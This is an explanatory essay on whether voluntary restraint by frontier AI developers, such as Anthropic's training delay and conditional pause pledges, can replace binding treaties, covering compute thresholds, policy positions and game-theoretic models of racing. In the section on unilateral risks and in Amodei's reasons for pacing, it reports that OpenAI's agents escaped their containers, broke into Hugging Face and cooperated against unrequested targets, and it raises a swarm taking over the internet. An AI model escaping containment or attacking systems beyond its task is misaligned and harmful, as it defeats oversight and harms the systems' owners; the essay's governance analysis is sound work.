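# Can voluntary leadership by example replace binding international agreements on frontier AI?

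## What leadership by example would have to achieve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company or government leads by example on frontier AI when it adopts restraint or safe practices without being obliged to, partly to get others to follow but without a prior promise that they will. The main alternative is a binding international agreement, which creates legal obligations between states, whether or not anyone can enforce them.

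In late 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model operates) and to improve the model's alignment with human values. No incident had forced the decision, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on rivals also waiting.

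For a delay like this to make a treaty unnecessary, the other companies able to train a comparable model, in China as well as in the United States, would have to slow down too. They would have to slow down by more than their own schedules would have slowed them anyway, and keep it up once waiting became expensive, even though nobody had the authority to make them. A treaty would add little if all of them did this. But if even one capable developer carried on at full speed, the delay might mainly change who trains the next model first.

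### Large training runs and who can carry them out

A training run turns data into a working model. Thousands of chips adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, operations per second, which measures hardware speed. A training run is large if it uses more than a stated number of FLOP.

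Legislators have already set training-compute thresholds for regulating AI models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, starts at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. There is much less agreement on an international limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a ceiling above which training would be illegal. These ceilings differ by a factor of up to 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

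The strictest of these figures also appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. According to the draft, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, about a week. At the same rate, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 would take 16,000 of them about ten weeks.

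Training computation is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what lawmakers worry about. The draft treaty acknowledges that a limit on capabilities would be preferable, but a regulator can count FLOP before a run begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. However, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. A developer can also reach frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold, for instance by fine-tuning a smaller model or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats thresholds as only a useful first screen. These problems affect a voluntary pledge as much as a treaty, because a company could keep its promise about FLOP and still advance capabilities.

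For now, very few actors matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year. Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect writes in The Korea Times essay *AI race needs a brake pedal* that the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. The chip supply is even more concentrated. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, and depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

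Both approaches are easier when few actors are involved. Leadership by example has to influence only a handful of companies, and a treaty could start with two governments. But each holdout also matters more, since a single company that refuses may be a large part of the frontier.

### Unilateral or joint, binding or not, enforced or not

People who argue about "voluntary" and "binding" measures often merge three questions: whether one actor restrains itself or several do so together, whether a legal obligation exists, and whether anyone can penalize violators. The answers combine in eight ways, seven of which have a reasonably clear example, though several of the examples come from outside AI.

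| | One actor | Several actors together |
|---|---|---|
| Not binding, not enforced | Anthropic's six-week delay | The French-led AI safety declaration of 2026 |
| Not binding, enforced | No clear example | The Financial Action Task Force's standards |
| Binding, not enforced | France's 1974 statements on nuclear tests | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Binding, enforced | California's SB 53 | The Montreal Protocol |

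The French-led declaration commits its signatories to share information and warn one another of serious incidents. Canada, Japan, Norway and other governments endorsed it, along with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau did not object to its content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

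A commitment can also be legally binding without anyone to enforce it, or enforced without being law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself through public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though no authority could have compelled it to stop. The Biological Weapons Convention binds most of the world's states but has no inspectors. The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, are not treaty law, but foreign banks may treat a country with suspicion if it is on one of the task force's public lists of poor performers. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, proposes an international standards body for AI modeled on those in global finance. One cell is empty because a company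 that polices its own pledge can usually rewrite it.

Domestic law causes the most confusion because it is binding at home but internationally is still leadership by example. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so the statute is as binding as any other law on the developers it covers, but it creates no obligation in China. The same would be true of a federal statute that capped training runs across the United States. Governor Newsom himself used SB 53 as an example for others to follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his signing statement, in which he presented the law as a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders".

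In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. The commitment is joint in that several companies act together under it, but only one state takes part.

A conditional commitment falls between an example and an agreement. It is a promise to hold back only if, or only as long as, named others do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a similar promise. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own development until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Such a promise puts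 Anthropic at little disadvantage if rivals are careless. It also gives each rival some reason to be careful, provided that rivals believe it and Anthropic can tell what they are doing.

### Three tests for a substitute

Leadership by example can replace a treaty only if it produces the same restraint the treaty would have. That depends on how many of the actors that matter take part (participation), how far their behaviour departs from what they would have done anyway (depth), and whether they keep to that change (compliance).

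A pledge can achieve full participation and compliance without changing what anyone does. Suppose five companies can train frontier models, three in the United States and two in China. One announces that it will start no training run above 10^27 FLOP for a year and invites the others to do the same. All four join, and at the end of the year outside auditors confirm that nobody broke the pledge. But the companies' internal plans from before the pledge show that the largest run any of them intended for that year was 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The pledge had no depth because it didn't change the size or start date of any run.

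If the ceiling were lowered to 2 × 10^26 and three of the five companies had planned something larger, the pledge would have depth, because those three would have to give something up. That would also give each of them a motive to stay out, or to join and quietly resume in the seventh month. Strengthening a pledge on one test tends to weaken it on another, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence by itself. Miailhe's essay reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution. That is broad participation, but each company chooses its own threshold, so the count doesn't show how much any of them has given up.

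Treaties can fail the same tests, because states may decline to join, agree only to what they already do, or cheat. Leadership by example should therefore be compared with a treaty that governments might actually conclude. Trager sees little hope that the United States and China will agree at present to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Leadership by example then has a lower standard to meet, since even weak voluntary restraint may be better than a treaty that does not exist. But voluntary restraint and any achievable treaty could both fall short of what the risk requires.

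### Replacing a treaty or preparing the way for one

Many people who favour voluntary restraint do not expect it to replace binding rules. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described a plan in which companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what an international authority might one day require. Individual countries would then implement those requirements, and eventually an authority would inspect every effort above a threshold of capability or computation. Under this plan, the voluntary step succeeds if binding rules follow. The claim that leadership by example can make those rules unnecessary is much stronger.

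The two claims call for different evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy in 2023, and that the principles behind such policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. This account should be read with some caution because Anthropic is describing its own influence. Even if it is accurate, the laws support the claim that voluntary leadership can be a first step towards binding rules. They give little support to the claim that it can replace such rules, since legislators evidently thought that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

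Miailhe offers the ozone layer as a precedent for the gradual route. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and provided only shared definitions and a forum for comparing data. Within two months researchers had published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years later governments agreed to the binding Montreal Protocol. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because the binding agreement grew out of a weaker treaty rather than one actor's restraint.

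A first step can also be deliberately temporary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, he would resume research and development as slowly as possible without losing. Under this plan, a pause that nobody copies could still succeed, because its purpose is to start negotiations.

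### Risks that one actor can reduce alone

How much one actor's restraint can achieve also depends on the danger. Some harms begin inside a single company, which can prevent them whatever its rivals do. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containers and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. Better containment at OpenAI could have stopped that attack even if no other developer had changed anything. Anthropic's chief executive argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse a system depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether humans lose control of it on how carefully the developer trains it.

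Much of what Anthropic did during its delay is useful whether or not other companies copy it. Mathur reports that the company set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which makes its weights harder to steal. Anthropic also says that it introduced safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and that it did so on its own and at reasonable cost. But it doubts that it can do the same with stronger protections. According to a RAND report it cites, the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community.

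Other harms cross borders and depend on what every developer does. A user whom one model refuses can try another, and an epidemic that starts with the help of a badly guarded model can also infect the customers of a well-guarded one. If developer *i* has a probability *p*_i of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the probabilities are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*_1)(1 − *p*_2)…(1 − *p*_n). As an illustration, if four careful developers each have a probability of 1 percent and a careless one has 10 percent, the total risk is 13.5 percent. If one careful developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls to 12.7 percent. If all four do, it is still 10 percent. If the careful developers stay at 1 percent and the careless one matches them, the total falls to 4.9 percent.

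The calculation leaves out competition, which can make matters worse. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic uses this argument to justify a weaker promise of its own, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some measures Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry were unilateral commitments in the earlier policy. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Its reasoning is still sound as far as it goes, and it fits the standard economics of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) observes that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures while the benefits spread to everyone, which encourages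 free-riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without contributing to it.

They also describe an exception, in which a great power may gain enough from safety to pay for it regardless of what others contribute. The United States is the obvious candidate, since a single American law could cover the companies that hold most of the world's computing capacity. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers may intensify the race.

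How long such a power could hold back alone depends on its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match the leading developer's current capability. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The two measures are hard to compare, since one is in months and the other in test scores, but neither suggests a lead of several years. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the United States would use up its lead long before then, and China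 would have to slow down too. If a few months of extra care are enough, a leading developer might manage them without any followers.

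## Who argues for example, for law and for a treaty

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of leading by example, also wants Congress to legislate and the United States to seek coordination with China. He and his critics disagree mostly about what rivals will do when one developer slows down, and therefore about whether an example, a shared standard, a national law or a treaty has to come first.

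### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory the race to the top. One company adopts a safe practice, and its rivals follow because they would otherwise lose something they want. He expects this to happen in several ways. Competitors can adopt a safety technique once its inventor publishes it. A company known for responsible behaviour attracts talented people, so others have to match its behaviour, and customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. Detailed public analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the industry.

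He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because few people can do frontier research and companies compete hard for them. But the evidence is one executive's recollection about his own company, and he gives no numbers.

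Under the theory, as Amodei admits, a company has the most influence when it leads, but it has to build stronger models to stay ahead, which speeds up everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, based his objection on this in December 2026. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

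Amodei replies that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Settling the question would require knowing how much faster rivals moved because of Anthropic's models and how much more safely they acted because of its practices, and both are hard to measure.

The race to the top suits some practices better than others. A company can publish a risk report to impress job candidates without delaying anything. A company that postpones a training run loses revenue and perhaps its competitive position, and a candidate who wants to work on the strongest model may even see the delay as a drawback. The race to the top should therefore be better at getting companies to participate than at getting them to make demanding commitments.

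### Why Amodei also wants laws

Amodei does not rely on example alone for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

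He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and that commitment was the only part of the proposal that was leadership by example. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

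In November, Anthropic's CEO put more weight on legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", since a single defector could put the public at risk. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. The law would also require embedded evaluators, restrict recursive self-improvement and moderate the pace of capability advances across the industry.

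Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic currently makes itself wait 14 days, so he wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one his company has adopted voluntarily. The gap may narrow, since Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that may grow longer. But some gap would be expected if waiting is much less of a disadvantage when every competitor has to wait too.

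Amodei also supported law in an earlier essay, quoted by Lawfare, that called for both voluntary action by companies and government action that would "bind everyone". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing that went further than President Trump's executive order on AI. The essay behind that report, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also gives a good argument for acting before the law does. In it, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If AI advances much faster than legislatures can act, leading by example can at least fill part of the gap until they do.

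An American law would still not bind developers in China. Amodei's main answer is to protect the American lead. He would stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. His plan therefore depends on the United States keeping its lead rather than on China following Anthropic's example.

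Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, he disagrees with treaty supporters mainly about what is feasible. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much its benefits are worth.

### Being careful without knowing what rivals do

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They say that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The company had paused work on its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman conclude that developers need shared standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

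They propose two principles for these standards. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

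But a standard is shared only if rivals accept it, and Altman and Brockman name no authority that could compel rivals to accept one. A developer that ignored the thresholds would keep the advantage that the standard is supposed to remove. A formal agreement among the companies might also be unlawful. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, asks whether American antitrust law would treat a joint decision to restrict production as cartel behaviour.

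OpenAI could reply that an authority needs something to measure before it can enforce anything. The company has published its perplexity results over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. This is a modest case of leadership by example, because OpenAI gave something up without a promise that others would do the same. Rivals could adopt the same measure, but OpenAI's publishing its results gives them no strong reason to slow down.

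Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is more pessimistic about acting alone. They argue that one company can pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company leads. They warn, as Anthropic's scaling policy does, that the least cautious developers could catch up. For a pause to achieve much, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The developers would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark think this would be harder than earlier arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

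Anthropic therefore made a conditional commitment. It would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same and the necessary means of verification existed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

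Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals and each has an 80 percent chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all four join is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the figure falls to about 6 percent. However, a conditional promise is supposed to make the decisions depend on one another, since each company that joins reduces the disadvantage of joining for the next. If that doesn't happen, a requirement of unanimity can easily fail even when each company is likely to join.

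Anthropic has two partial answers. It promised to help develop the verification needed to meet its condition, and in November it delayed a training run although its rivals had not agreed to. The first answer still leaves out China, the hardest participant to bring in. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* observes that the country's name never appears in Anthropic's analysis, and argues that a global pause is out of reach without Beijing.

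### A binding halt

Others want states to prohibit the most dangerous AI development. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

A month later the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, set out what such a prohibition could involve in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments have to stop training before that point. It argues that the halt has to cover every country, because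 a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, and that each government must be able to verify what the others are doing, because they do not trust one another.

MIRI's team also estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Because of these rough estimates, made in late 2025, the team does not think that even a very generous example by one great power would be enough.

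Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. That upper limit is low by current standards; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity-use data, inspections and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips.

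The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limit on computation. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10^24 FLOP with only 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years. Unless research slowed, a run too small to need approval could then produce a model as capable as one that the treaty originally banned.

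Parties to the treaty would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed outside. They would respond to a violator first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt its work in other ways. These measures are the main advantage of a treaty over an example, because someone who sets an example can do little to those who don't follow it except stop setting it.

The authors concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government worries enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. But they argue that governments could start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as concern grows. Miotti and Wasil had earlier drafted a treaty with a global cap on computation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but three years later no such treaty exists. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*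 (2025), the parties to their treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

A halt would also have serious drawbacks. MIRI's team accepts that a halt would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. That reply will persuade only someone who believes that superintelligence may arrive soon and that developers are not on course to control it. If the danger is small or distant, the treaty is hard to justify.

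In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. It would restrain American companies far more than any pledge they have made, but like any US law it would not bind China.

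### Government-backed pacing and distrust of the companies

Some people want to slow AI development without a ban, but do not think companies should organise the slowdown. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for pacing with government backing in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase that Amodei's September essay took up. Ramos's response to that essay gives the fullest argument for government leadership. Ramos argues that developers need more time, but that the public has reason to distrust a slowdown they design, because they profit from the products whose risks they assess. If the government called for the slowdown instead, the distrust would ease, and officials could use the time to build an independent oversight body and hire the experts it would need.

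Ramos also writes that Amodei's proposals might be an effort to pre-empt government rules as pressure for them grew in Congress and among the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei may be sincere but points to his incentives, since Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when he called for others to slow down.

Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism, because in it he took positions that people who want to avoid regulation do not usually hold. He asked for a law that could stop his own company's training runs, opposed a broad federal ban on stricter state rules, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations.

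Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, as arguing that Anthropic must now be judged by its lobbying. According to Bullock, the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, but says he will change his mind if it puts significant resources behind a bill like the one Amodei describes. This is a fair test, and the new Congress that meets in January 2027 should offer chances to apply it.

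Others believe Amodei is sincere but find his proposals too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods would let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies could then continue on a dangerous course with official approval. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports or tests without changing much. Amodei defends his list as a minimum. It would add the power to block a model, which no company can provide by voluntary example.

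This effort needs a government that wants to lead it. Ramos notes that Trump rejected the need for AI regulation within hours of the industry leaders' appeal in September. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic majorities pass. Supporters would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

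National or allied pacing would also leave out most of the world. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies alone cannot govern risks as large as those Amodei describes, and calls for a United Nations General Assembly process on verification. That would improve participation, but involving more governments could delay any agreement.

### The case for keeping up the pace

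Trump starts from the same rivalry with China but reaches the opposite conclusion. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will close the gap. He has also played down broader concerns about AI and warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. If China would use any pause to catch up, and if the country with the best AI gains a lasting advantage, American restraint seems to help China.

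Amodei and Mowshowitz accept that the rivalry is real but think the United States has room to be more careful. Export controls and better security could slow China while American companies take precautions, and Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. Goldstein's account gives Trump some support, since Goldstein writes that the American lead depends mainly on better access to computing power and that China is determined to remove that advantage. Even so, the argument for speed addresses only the danger of losing the race, not the danger that an American company loses control of its own model.

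Goldstein, an American analyst, believes that Beijing has shown interest in AI safeguards largely to blunt the American advantage. The Chinese side has reasons for suspicion too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an academic commentary rather than an official statement, points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before it called for a slowdown. Amodei's essays could deepen such doubts, because he asks for cooperation with China on safety while urging the United States to cut off its supply of chips. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the purpose is to keep China behind. Despite their rivalry, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

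Each of these positions depends on a prediction about how rivals will behave, and evidence could show the prediction to be wrong.

| Position | What it expects rivals to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Copy safe practices to keep recruits and customers | Rivals copy only cheap practices, or speed up when the leader waits |
| Shared standards first | Hold back once all use the same measures and thresholds | Companies endorse the standards, then pass a threshold without the safeguards |
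| Conditional pause | Stop if they can verify that others have stopped | Reliable verification exists and developers still refuse |
| Binding halt | Continue unless states can stop them | Rivals accept long and costly restraint without any obligation, or states join a treaty and evade it |
| Government-backed pacing | Accept limits from a government that they would not accept from a competitor | Developers evade the limits or move their training abroad |
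| No slowdown | Use any pause to catch up | China slows down when the United States does |
| Company restraint forestalls regulation | Offer pledges and oppose strict laws | Companies spend heavily to pass laws that constrain them |
| Company restraint is too weak | Match the leader's precautions and keep racing | Rivals follow the leader in long delays, and serious incidents become rare as models improve |

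## What game theory predicts when one actor holds back first

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show which responses to a pause follow from which assumptions about what rivals want, what they know and whether they will deal with each other again, but it cannot predict how OpenAI or the Chinese government will actually respond.

### Two games with opposite answers

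Two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows how much a developer values each outcome (its payoff) in two different games.

| The developer | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer scores higher by racing whatever its rival does: 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a developer does best by doing the same as its rival. Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone.

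Suppose developer A chooses first and developer B sees that choice before making its own. In the assurance game, if A holds back, B can get 5 by holding back too or 3 by racing, so it holds back. A also knows that B would race if A raced, so holding back first gets A 5 instead of 1. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if A holds back, B can get 3 by holding back too or 5 by racing, so it races. A then gets 0, which is less than it would have got by racing.

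Moving first helps in the assurance game because neither developer has to guess what the other will do. If they chose at the same moment and A thought that B would restrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff would be 5*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. A would restrain only if *p* was above one third. If restraining alone had a payoff of −10 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above about 85 percent. Two developers that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because each fears that the other will race.

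Writers on AI disagree about which game applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models act in strategic situations, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That classification is not a finding, but it would explain why companies copy a rival's risk reports more readily than its delays. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If developing superintelligence has a non-negligible chance of starting a war, producing an uncontrolled system or disrupting a state's own politics, the United States and China would both prefer that neither developed it.

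The risk of catastrophe needed to make restraint the best answer to restraint depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the prisoner's dilemma includes a probability *q* that racing, by one developer or both, ends in a catastrophe with a payoff of −20 for each, then racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 5 − 25*q*. This falls below the 3 from joint restraint once *q* exceeds 8 percent. Racing is still the best answer to a rival that races, because the rival has already created the danger, so the dilemma has become an assurance game. If a rival holds back, a government that puts the risk at 5 percent would still do best to race, while one that puts it at 10 percent would do best to hold back too.

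*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. It recommends that the United States pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts and avoid provoking a race. American restraint could preserve a situation that both countries prefer if this assessment of China is right, but it could give China an advantage if the assessment is wrong.

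### When the rivals meet again

Developers release models year after year, so each can respond to its rival's racing by racing too. In each period of this repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer receives *T* = 5 if it races while the other holds back, *R* = 3 if both hold back, and *P* = 1 if both race. Each developer holds back until it learns that the other has started racing, and then races for good. The weight a developer gives to the next period relative to the present one is *d*. The detection lag, *k*, is the number of periods between a breach and the other developer's learning of it.

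A developer that always restrains gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. One that secretly starts racing gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth (*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* × *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − *d*^*k*(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to:

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If a period is a quarter of a year and *d* is 0.9, then 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. Restraint therefore holds with a detection lag of six quarters, but not with seven. The limit shrinks quickly as temptation grows. If *T* were 9 instead of 5, restraint would hold only with a lag of two quarters or less.

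*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives a continuous-time version of this condition. It also shows that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them. If states expect that they could not enforce any agreement, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. Existing treaties may therefore come disproportionately from areas where monitoring was already feasible.

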